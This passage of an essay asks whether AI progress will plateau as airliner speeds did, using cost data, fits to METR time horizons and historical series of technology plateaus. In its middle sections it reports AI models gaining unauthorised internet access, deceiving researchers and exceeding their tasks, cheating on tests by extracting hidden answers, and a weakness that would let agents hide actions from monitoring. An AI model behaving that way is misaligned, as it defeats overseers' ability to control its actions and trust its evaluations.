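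Others draw different forecasts from the same history. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) argued that aviation kept advancing after speeds levelled off, as aircraft became safer, more efficient and cheaper to run. On this reading, progress in AI would change direction rather than stop. *When Technology Hits a Wall* (2026), from the consultancy Korn Ferry, asks whether AI will level off as airspeed did, but also suggests that AI may help engineers design faster aircraft. The blog post *This is NOT the worst LLM you'll ever use* compares AI with the top speed of cars and disputes the common remark that today's model is the worst anyone will ever use.

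Of these, only Raffel goes through the causes one by one, and he presents his conclusion as a question. The answer depends on evidence about each cause.

### Does each gain cost more?

The best evidence on cost comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025). *The Price of Progress* estimates how the cost of running a benchmark changed over time for AI models with the same score. It uses past prices from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. AI companies charge by the *token*, a piece of text about the length of a short word, so the study calculated the cost of running a benchmark by multiplying a model's price per token by the number of tokens it used. The study concentrated on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

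| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a fall in price by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, though the software estimate rests on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall at all. Some of the decline came from cheaper chips and stronger competition. After allowing for both, they attribute a factor of about 3 a year to more efficient models and software. Raffel cites another Epoch AI estimate that is close to this, in which the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year.

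Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose by 3 to 18 times a year. The two trends are compatible. If the price of computing falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, the best result becomes ten times as expensive. Newer models use more computing because they are often larger and they generate long chains of reasoning before they answer.

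Cegłowski's first cause therefore applies to AI. If the cost of the best result tripled each year, it would be a hundred times as high after about four years. If it rose eighteenfold each year, it would reach that level in less than two. Customers and developers cannot pay for such increases indefinitely.

It is less clear what happens when they stop paying more. Airliners stopped getting faster because supersonic ones stayed expensive. A supersonic airliner uses three to seven times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary one, depending on the estimate. If the fuel needed at a given speed had fallen as fast as the price of AI at a given score, this extra fuel use would have disappeared in little more than a year. At the rate airliners have become more efficient since 1970, it would take roughly 170 to 300 years.

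Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast AI would have improved without higher spending on each answer. With the cost of running the benchmark held constant, scores on GPQA-Diamond rose about half as fast. For models under a tight price limit, progress on that benchmark has nearly stopped. Cost made much less difference on the other two benchmarks, where record scores rose 12 to 14 per cent faster than cost-adjusted ones. In mathematics, a model that cost 10 cents to run could match what a one-dollar model had done about three months earlier.

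These comparisons leave out the cost of training, and part of the efficiency gain may depend on ever larger experiments. If it does, a limit on spending would slow AI more than these figures suggest. Even so, they suggest that progress will slow once spending stops growing, and they give little reason to expect it to stop completely, as the rise in airliner speeds did in 1958.

### Do the pauses of 2026 resemble the supersonic ban?

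In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that could let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the pause lasted about a twentieth of the doubling time.

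That same September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Developers had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. In tests, it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond the tasks they had given it, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg, 2026).

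The US government imposed the supersonic ban on every civil aircraft over American land, and it has lasted 53 years. OpenAI, by contrast, restricted only itself, for days in one case and weeks in the other, and lifted the restrictions once it was satisfied with its own repairs. Outsiders had less reason to be satisfied, because the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

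The harm also falls on different people. Concorde's passengers did not suffer from its sonic boom, so airlines could have ignored it if governments had let them. A model that exceeds its instructions is a problem for the customer who bought it, so its maker has a commercial reason to fix the fault even without regulation. That reason is weaker when the victim is an outsider, such as a company whose systems an agent has entered during a test.

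AI would resemble supersonic aviation more closely if the harm came from capability itself. Designers of supersonic aircraft in the 1960s could not remove the sonic boom without giving up the speed. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to do more on its own, and it failed by going beyond what anyone had authorised. If useful autonomy and unauthorised action are hard to separate, each more capable model will need stronger controls, and at some point the controls may take longer to develop than the model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 within two months, which suggests that it has not reached that point, though competing with Anthropic for the same customers also gives it an incentive to decide that a model is safe enough.

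The absence of a ban on AI in 2026 does not show that none will come. The 1973 rule came nine years after the Air Force's tests over Oklahoma City. The FAA accepted at the time that better technology might justify changing the rule, as The National Law Review notes, but it did not propose a replacement until 2026. A government that restricted AI after a serious accident might also call the measure temporary and keep it for decades.

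### Are today's models good enough?

Some users already see little benefit in better models. The economist Arnold Kling writes in *Is AI Progress Stalling?* that he does nothing with AI that he could not have done two years earlier. Raffel describes how the programmer Simon Willison asked Fable, Anthropic's most powerful model, to fix a simple fault in a user interface. The model built a framework for running the program and taking screenshots, then changed two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. He also cites reports that models anyone can download and run on an ordinary computer are now nearly as good as the leading models of late 2025 as coding assistants.

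These examples show that many tasks no longer need the best model, but not that buyers have stopped wanting it. OpenAI presents GPT-6.2 Astra as a model for complex professional work such as financial modelling and science, and claims that it beats Anthropic's best model on a benchmark of such work "at a fraction of the cost". Companies probably advertise both capability and price because customers care about both. The revenue of the leading AI companies is still growing quickly, but the totals do not separate spending by people who need the most capable model from spending by people who would be content with last year's.

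Demand for AI capability may last longer than demand for aircraft speed did, because each doubling of speed saves half as much time as the last. A 5,400 km flight takes six hours at 900 km/h. Doubling the speed saves three hours, doubling it again saves one and a half, and the next doubling saves 45 minutes. Each doubling also costs more than the last. By contrast, when an AI model's time horizon doubles, the model can take over tasks that are twice as long, and each such task is worth about twice as much in wages.

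The rising cost of frontier AI can be roughly compared with what buyers would pay for it. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, and the most a buyer would pay for a task at the edge of a model's ability grows at about the same rate. The cost of frontier results on benchmarks has grown 3- to 18-fold. Value keeps up with cost at the low end of that range, but at the high end cost eventually overtakes value, and buyers would then choose a cheaper model, as the airlines chose the 747. The comparison mixes different kinds of task and leaves out the work of checking a model that succeeds half the time. But AI usually starts out far cheaper than the wages it replaces, so even a fast rise in cost could take some years to exceed what buyers would pay.

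Demand may also jump once AI reaches a certain level of reliability. A model that completes 90 per cent of its tasks correctly may need a person to check everything, while one that completes 99.9 per cent may not. The improvement looks small on a benchmark but saves most of the remaining labour. Korn Ferry quotes the scientist and engineer Babak Parviz as saying that air travellers care about cost and safety "even more than they do about speed". If buyers of AI have similar priorities, they may pay more for reliability than for the ability to solve harder problems, and developers seeking revenue will improve reliability first.

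### Which AI measure corresponds to speed?

A forecaster who says that "AI will go the way of aviation" still has to choose a measure, and aviation offers at least three.

| Aviation | Possible counterpart in AI | Forecast if AI repeats aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed record | Best result of any model at any price | Rises for some years after ordinary models level off, then stops |
| Speed of airliners | Best result within a fixed budget | Levels off early, so most people's models stay about as capable as they are |
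| Cost per seat | Price of a fixed level of performance | Falls for decades while use grows |

Raffel is mainly concerned with the top row, while the Taipei Times column bases its optimism on the bottom row. Both can be right. If frontier models became too expensive for ordinary use while today's level of performance became almost free, AI would have reached a plateau by one measure and improved enormously by the other. Concorde served a small group of passengers with large budgets, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that rising frontier costs could leave the best models to a similar group of users.

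The answer for the middle row depends on the benchmark. Within a tight budget, GPQA-Diamond scores have nearly levelled off but the mathematics scores have not, so the same paper could be used to support either forecast.

The three measures are also more closely connected in AI than in aviation. Falling costs never made airliners faster, but an AI user can spend the money saved on more computation, by letting the model reason for longer or make several attempts. Within limits, each tenfold increase in computation adds a roughly equal amount to performance, so if the price of computation falls by a constant factor every year, a fixed budget buys a steady improvement. Training a small model to imitate a large one is one exception, because it makes an existing level of performance cheaper without making the next level easier to reach. But as long as computation gets cheaper and extra computation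 still helps, falling costs should keep improving performance.

### Is there a sound barrier for intelligence?

Airliners stopped getting faster near the speed of sound, where drag rises steeply. Flying beyond that speed was possible but cost airlines too much. One objection to the comparison with AI is that intelligence has no such obstacle, and nobody has found one. The equivalent in AI would be a level of performance above which each further gain suddenly became far more expensive, but this could exist even if intelligence had no maximum.

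Aeronautical engineers could measure drag in wind tunnels and work out what a supersonic airliner would cost to fly before anyone built one. AI researchers have no comparable theory. They rely on *scaling laws*, which are observed patterns in how models improve as developers add data and computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which is sceptical of forecasts that AI will soon level off, concedes that nobody knows why these laws hold or whether they might stop. There is therefore no basis for ruling out a barrier or for placing one just above the models of 2026.

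Some researchers look for the obstacle in physical resources instead. Air Street Press' *AI progress, after 2025* describes an exchange in which Tim Dettmers argued that hardware, energy and cost set hard limits that will increasingly constrain AI, and Dan Fu replied that efficiency gains continue to compound despite those limits. This dispute is easier to settle than one about the nature of intelligence, because hardware, energy and cost can be measured. Price data up to November 2025 fit Fu's view of efficiency, but the best results are becoming more expensive, as Dettmers's view of the frontier would suggest.

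The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so no law of physics prevents human-level intelligence from running on little power, but present methods may not be able to achieve it. Similarly, no law of physics limited airliners to the speeds propellers could reach, but airlines needed the jet engine to fly faster.

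## Whether a slowdown can be seen in the curve before it comes

Even if nobody knows where a barrier to AI progress might be, a forecaster can look for signs of one in past measurements. Growth on an S-curve slows before the curve levels off, so a careful fit might reveal the ceiling in advance. Researchers have tried this with METR's time horizons and disagree about whether the slowdown has already begun.

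### How little early data reveal about the ceiling

As a function of time, the logistic curve is

f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0))).

As before, K is the ceiling and r the initial growth rate. The level at time t is f(t), t0 is the time of the inflection point, and the constant e is about 2.718.

Long before t0, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the curve is almost exactly K × e^(r(t − t0)), which is exponential growth. Doubling the ceiling K and moving the inflection point t0 later by one doubling time leaves this expression unchanged. Early data can therefore determine the growth rate quite well but place almost no constraint on the ceiling.

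Suppose two logistic curves start at 1 with the same growth rate r, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. When an exponential with the same start and rate has doubled three times, to 8, the first curve has reached 7.5 and the second 7.9, a difference of 6 per cent despite the tenfold difference in their ceilings.

METR can't measure time horizons that precisely. In January 2026 it put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an error interval from 170 to 729 (METR, 2026). The top of the interval is 2.3 times the estimate. The two curves in the example differ by that factor only after more than seven doublings, when the lower one has passed its inflection point and reached 63 per cent of its ceiling. Combining estimates for many models reduces the random error, but METR tests the models on largely the same tasks, so some errors affect all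 the estimates and do not average out.

A slowdown should appear first in the growth rate. When a logistic curve reaches a fifth of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by a fifth from its initial value. Changing the test can shift the measured growth rate by as much. When METR revised its tasks and testing software in January 2026, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A fall of a fifth in the growth rate would have raised it back to 164. By then, the curve would be only two doublings of the underlying exponential from its inflection point. METR's doubling times range from 89 days for models since 2024 to 196 for the whole period since 2019, so a forecaster would have between six months and a little over a year to notice the slowdown before the inflection point.

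### An inflection point in June 2025

In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani, of the University of Pennsylvania, concluded in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the inflection point had already passed. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that METR counts as the most capable of their time. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which means that the logistic curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

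Much of that difference comes from the scale. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10 per cent error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their logistic curve to the horizons themselves and compared both curves on that scale, which gives the newest models far more weight than the old ones. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes, and a curve that misses it by 10 per cent adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors. GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, so a curve that put it at zero would add only 29. The curve that best fits the last few models therefore has the lowest error. Over so short a stretch almost any growth looks like a straight line, and so does the middle of an S-curve, where the inflection point is.

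The last few models are also the ones that METR measures least precisely. Its interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so a curve that comes 13 minutes closer to the estimates, on average, may only be fitting their errors. On a logarithmic scale, a single logistic curve can only flatten, because its percentage growth rate always falls. But METR's doubling times were shorter when the trend was measured from 2023 instead of 2019, and shorter still when it was measured from 2024.

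Ge and colleagues also built a second model, which explains why growth might have looked exponential until now. It treats a time horizon as a product:

horizon = γ1 × base ability × (1 + γ2 × reasoning ability).

Base ability comes from larger models and more data. Reasoning ability comes from training a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Each ability follows its own logistic curve, and γ1 and γ2 are constants estimated from the data. The bracket equals 1 for models without reasoning.

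When two factors each double in a year, their product quadruples. If one of them levels off, the product still doubles each year, and it stops growing only when the second levels off too. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that a product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, slows as each factor levels off, and plateaus after the last one does. Growth can continue beyond that only if someone invents new factors.

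In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then bends towards a plateau. Its mean squared error was 204, compared with 340 for METR's simple exponential and 2,875 for a version with exponential growth in both factors. That last version includes a simple exponential as a special case, because γ2 can be close to zero, so it should be able to fit about as well as METR's. The method of fitting evidently affects these errors a great deal, which makes them a poor way to choose between S-curves and exponentials.

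Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison of errors unfair, because the curves came from different methods and had different numbers of parameters, and they tested each curve only on the data it was fitted to. They write that exponential growth could plausibly continue, and that they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it are rather than make their own. The paper later appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position*, with a bolder subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". The abstract still disclaims any rigorous forecast and adds a call for better ways to evaluate forecasts about AI.

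METR gives two reasons for not using a logistic curve. It has seen no sign that growth is slowing, and small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. The second reason is a good objection to the date in June 2025. But if early data can't locate a ceiling, the absence of a visible slowdown doesn't show that the ceiling is far away.

### What later models did to the two curves

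METR has since measured several more models. The table gives the 50 per cent time horizon for some of the leading ones.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Error interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
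| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | no reliable upper limit |

The first five rows come from METR's January 2026 revision. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so its current values differ somewhat. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which took them from METR's website.

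These results contradict the first curve, the single logistic, whose ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point. On the tasks METR used before January 2026, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had one of 109 minutes. A logistic curve with its inflection point between those releases must level off at three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes, nearly five hours, on the same tasks. METR had added this model to its chart in December 2025, but Ge and colleagues did not include it.

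Opus 4.5 alone would not refute the curve, because its error interval on those tasks reached down to 110 minutes. The newer tasks also give some models longer horizons, and GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at about five and a half hours at most. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is twice the raised ceiling, and the estimate for Mythos Preview is nearly three times the raised ceiling or more.

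These measurements don't rule out the second curve, which has separate factors for base ability and reasoning. It did not predict a plateau by the spring of 2026, and until July it hardly differs from METR's exponential. If anything, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were above both curves. Only measurements of later models can show whether the plateau exists.

Such a test became difficult just when it was due. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or longer. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks above eight hours and estimated the rest. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. If a model completes almost everything, the result depends on a few failures. Lee quotes METR's David Rein on the estimate for Opus 4.6: "When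 we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a further problem in June because it cheated more often than any public model METR (2026) had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. Its estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated such runs, and METR considered none of these estimates reliable. The lowest would put GPT-5.6 Sol behind Mythos Preview, which might look like the start of a plateau, while the highest would mean that growth had become much faster.

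The longer tasks in METR's November evaluations allow a newer estimate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the time horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

This is also some evidence against the second curve. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was on METR's trend and the horizon doubled every seven months after it, the curve was at about six hours in early June 2026. By then both factors had reached their inflection points, so each could at most double again, and the curve had to level off below about 24 hours, which is short of a working week of around 40. But the new tasks differ from those Ge and colleagues used, and METR's previous change of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by half. An increase of that size would explain most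 of the gap between 24 and 40 hours.

The doubling time of 3.6 months is longer than the 89 days, or 2.9 months, that METR reported in January for models since 2024. Growth may have slowed by about a fifth, which would be an early warning on an S-curve, but a different set of tasks can also change the estimate by this much, as it did in METR's January revision.

### Measures that bend at different times

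Results on OpenAI's own research tasks differ from those on METR's. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's coding agents completed such tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026 the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's formula for the probability of success gives a rough estimate of time horizons from these four figures. The 50 per cent horizon grew from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. Both 80 per cent values are less certain because they are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than those in the data, but they fit what Naam found using more detailed figures. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he also arrives at 16 minutes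 for OpenAI, and he finds that the 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest.

The same agents therefore quickly became much better at long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones. On METR's own tasks the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR's chart would not show a slowdown that affected only reliability.

Progress is even harder to plot for work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" when METR asks them to design evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Two verbal ratings aren't enough to determine whether progress is exponential or slowing. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

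Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks that the problem affects every measure of AI. Judging whether progress is speeding up or slowing down requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of ability, as each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature, and Lewis argues that AI has no such scale. Scores on a benchmark that reports the percentage of correct answers have to flatten as they approach 100, however much the models improve. Time horizons have no such maximum, but Fithian's comparison of 2-minute and 30-minute tasks suggests that they are not an even scale either.

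If Lewis is right, the date of an inflection point has little meaning, because it depends on the units. A plateau doesn't, because if models stop completing longer tasks, their horizon stops rising whatever units the chart uses. A plateau can still be specific to the tasks, though, and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers METR's tasks unrealistic and the sample of people who supplied the human times too small and biased. His criticism mostly concerns what a long time horizon means for real work, so it would apply equally if the horizon had stopped growing.

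### Slowdowns that forecasters called too early

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten to people who dismiss AI forecasts by saying that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. He agrees that growth must end at some point, but objects that people tend to expect it to end around the time they are looking at the data.

He gives three examples. The United Nations has repeatedly projected that falling birth rates were about to level off, but in country after country they kept falling. The World Energy Outlook, an annual report by the International Energy Agency, forecast year after year that the growth of solar power would level off, but it continued at the same pace. The third example is the paper by Ge and colleagues, because the next model that METR measured after their analysis was far above their curve.

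The birth-rate case also shows that such forecasts can eventually be right. Alexander mentions that South Korea's rate may have stopped falling in the year before he wrote. He collected the examples to illustrate one kind of mistake, so they can't show whether it is more common than the opposite one, which Stine made when he extended his speed curve to 1982. Comparing how often each occurs would require a sample of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out.

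Alexander also notes that understanding the process is better than extrapolating. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can forecast the peak of an epidemic while cases are still growing exponentially. Part of the AI trend may be predictable in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from success and failure on practice problems. If developers have been raising the share of computing power that goes to this training, any progress due to that increase has to slow by the time the share reaches 100 per cent, even if total computing power keeps growing.

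METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October 2026, and found no sign of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop AI progress over the next 12 months. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and had no confidence in this conclusion. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

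### A rule for when nothing else is known

For people who do not trust any model of the process, Alexander proposes *Lindy's Law*, the rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. This estimate follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend has lasted T years and will last L years in total, the fraction that has already passed, T/L, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

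The trend ends within the next s years if L is less than T + s. That is the same as saying that T/L is greater than T/(T + s). Since every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the probability is

1 − T/(T + s) = s/(T + s).

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes T about seven years. The rule then gives a 2/9 (22 per cent) chance that the trend ends within two more years, and a 50 per cent chance that it ends within seven. If it lasts another two years, time horizons will grow about elevenfold at a doubling time of seven months, or about a hundredfold at 3.6 months. He therefore thinks anyone who confidently predicts a plateau below some dangerous level has to explain what they know that the rule leaves out.

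The figure of 22 per cent is less firm than its derivation suggests, first because it depends on the choice of trend and start date, which the rule does not specify. Alexander notes that the trend could be dated from 2017 instead, which lowers the figure to 18 per cent. But Ge and colleagues attribute recent growth to reasoning, and OpenAI's first reasoning model was about 20 months old when Alexander wrote. If the trend is dated from that model, T is 1.7 years and the chance that it ends within two years is 54 per cent.

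"About as long again" is ambiguous too. In the formula above, seven more years is the median, and the average is infinite, because a few trends would last extremely long. Alexander first states the law as a claim about the average and later as one about the median. Statisticians would call the formula a *Pareto distribution* with an exponent of 1, and Alexander himself wonders what that assumption means for AI. With an exponent of 2, the average remaining life is exactly seven years, and the chance of an end within two years becomes

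1 − (7/9)² = 40 per cent.

The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people began asking when AI progress would end only after it had become impressive and expensive. The expense may itself be a reason for it to end. The rule is also reasonable only for someone who knows nothing about the process. It would give an 80-year-old an even chance of living to 160. Everyone knows enough about human lifespans to reject that, and forecasters know at least something about AI, such as how fast its costs are rising.

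Still, the rule is a useful check on confidence in either direction. It gives a 22 per cent chance that the trend ends within two years, which is too high to dismiss, but a 78 per cent chance that it continues. Someone who is sure of a plateau by 2028 needs evidence strong enough to outweigh those odds, and the fit that put the inflection point in June 2025 was not strong enough.

### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves and Modis's single one

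The dispute between Kurzweil and Modis over whether technological progress is an endless chain of S-curves or a single large one runs into the same problem. Both descriptions fit the data equally well until the large curve starts to flatten.

A ceiling is hard to estimate even under good conditions. Modis put the ceiling for internet use at about 72 per cent, but the United States later reached about 92 per cent. He had many years of data by 2005, and the share could not exceed 100 per cent. One possible reason for the error is that smartphones brought in people who had never wanted a computer, which would be a small example of Kurzweil's chain. Time horizons have no known maximum, so a ceiling fitted to them could be wrong by a much larger factor.

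Kurzweil's view has the opposite weakness, because it allows every slowdown to be temporary, and a new S-curve is hard to see while the old one is large. Suppose the S-curve with a ceiling of 100 has a successor with a ceiling of 10,000. The successor starts at 0.01 when the first curve is at 1, and initially doubles every period. After nine periods the first curve has reached 84 and is levelling off, while the successor is at only 5, so a plot of the total would show a plateau approaching. Five periods later the first curve is at 99 and the successor is at 161, and the total is growing fast again.

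Without the successor, the total after nine periods would look almost the same, but the plateau would be real. This happened in aviation, where no successor to the subsonic jet reached ordinary passengers. Ge and colleagues use their second model to make a similar point, that whether AI levels off depends on whether researchers find another improvement as large as reasoning. They leave that question to experts in the field.

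## What a larger sample of technologies shows

Aviation is only one case, so it can't show how often technologies reach a plateau. Suppose a forecaster starts by treating every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely for the share of technologies that stop improving within some period. After one case that stopped, there is a 90 per cent chance that the true share lies between 22 and 97 per cent. After twenty cases, six of which stopped, the 90 per cent range is 17 to 49 per cent. That range is still wide, but it makes it unlikely that technologies almost always or almost never plateau.

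A reference class can also correct for people choosing examples when they already know the outcomes. Everyone who compares AI with aviation, for instance, knows that aircraft stopped getting faster. The correction works only if whoever collects the cases ignores how they turned out.

### Progress and plateaus in eleven series

The closest thing to a larger sample of technologies is Jeffrey Heninger's *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), published by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. It covers eleven measures of performance, including the land speed record, the longest bridge span and the fuel efficiency of farm tractors. It identifies 23 periods of progress, lasting 5 to 78 years and averaging 20, and 18 plateaus, lasting 5 to 53 years and averaging 21. Each series begins with progress, so 12 of the 23 periods must have followed a plateau.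 Improvement therefore resumed after about two thirds of the plateaus before the data ended.

Even technologies that improved rapidly sometimes stopped improving. Lasers raised the record for light intensity ten-billion-fold in 16 years, but the record then did not change for 19 years.

Heninger suggests several possible causes of the plateaus, though he doesn't match them to particular cases. A technology may reach a physical limit, or a limit to the size of the system that uses it. Cheaper fuel may give manufacturers less reason to build efficient tractors. Researchers may turn to other work, as many did in the Second World War, or governments may regulate the technology. He also borrows an idea from Devendra Sahal, who studied the history of technology and whose 1981 book supplied some of the data. Sahal thought engineers improve one basic design until they have the best version of it,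 and progress then stalls until someone introduces another. This resembles Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, except that the wait between designs can last decades.

The averages are less reliable than they look. Heninger read the plateaus off the charts by eye, without statistical analysis, and two of them, in the energy of particle accelerators, were slowdowns rather than stops. Eight of the eleven series show only the best result to date, which by definition stays flat until someone beats it. At least three plateaus were still going when the data ended, so their full length is unknown. Eight of the 18 plateaus began between 1933 and 1943, when the Depression and the war affected every industry, so the cases are not independent. Most of the series come from an earlier AI Impacts search for sudden jumps in technology, and technologies that improve in jumps may also pause more often.

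### What the plateaus would mean for AI

To estimate when AI will stop improving, it is better to compare it with periods of progress that were still going at AI's present age than to add the 20-year average to 2019, when the AI trend began, and arrive at 2039. The average includes periods that ended within seven years, and AI has already outlasted those. AI Impacts gives enough dates to make the comparison for the 18 periods that ended in a plateau, whose median length was 14 years.

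| Start of the AI trend | Age in 2026 | Periods that lasted longer | Of these, ended within 5 more years | Ended within 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (first reasoning model) | 2 years | 18 | 4 (22%) | 7 (39%) |
| 2019 (first model in METR's series) | 7 years | 14 | 3 (21%) | 7 (50%) |
| 2012 (start of the boom in neural networks) | 14 years | 9 | 4 (44%) | 6 (67%) |

Even with the same sample, the chance of a plateau within five years doubles if the forecaster dates the trend from 2012 instead of 2019. All of these percentages are probably too high, because the table leaves out periods of progress that were still under way when the data ended. Including them gives 18 stops in about 460 years of progress, or 4 per cent a year. At that rate, AI would have an 8 per cent chance of reaching a plateau within two years, compared with 22 per cent under Lindy's Law, and about a one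 in three chance within ten.

A trend's age may also be better measured by how much growth it has produced than by how many years it has lasted. If AI time horizons have doubled every seven months since 2019, they have grown about 4,000-fold. If trends end because the available improvements or money run out, AI may be closer to the end of its trend than a technology that has improved more slowly over the same number of years.

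The evidence is clearer on how long a plateau might last. Of the 18 plateaus in the sample, 14 lasted at least ten years. If AI stops improving, there is little reason here to expect it to start again soon, unless AI itself speeds up the search for a new design.

### How well trends predict costs

Researchers use *hindcasting* to measure how far off a forecaster would have been by ignoring plateaus, since counting the plateaus does not show this. They pick a past year, make a forecast using only the data available then, and compare it with what happened.

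Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for the unit costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They tested six proposed laws. The two that matter most here are

Moore's law: cost = a × e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = b × (total number of units ever produced)^(−w),

where t is time and a, b, m and w are constants fitted to each technology. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft production, it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's was close behind. For all the laws that performed reasonably well, the square root of the error (measured on a logarithmic scale) grew by about 0.025 a year.

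Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how the errors should grow. Their forecasting rule is

y(t + τ) = y(t) + μ × τ,

where y is the logarithm of the cost, τ is the number of years ahead and μ is the average yearly change over the last m years. They assume that each year also brings a random shock, whose typical size K differs between technologies. The average squared error, in units of K², is then

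(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term in the second bracket comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second term comes from the error in the estimate of μ, which recurs in every year of the forecast. With five years of past changes, the typical error is about 1.5 K one year ahead, 7.7 K ten years ahead and 14 K twenty years ahead. With 16 years of past changes, the ten-year error falls to 4.3 K.

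Farmer and Lafond checked this against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted, apparently because good and bad years come in runs. Once they allowed for this, the errors grew with the forecast horizon much as expected.

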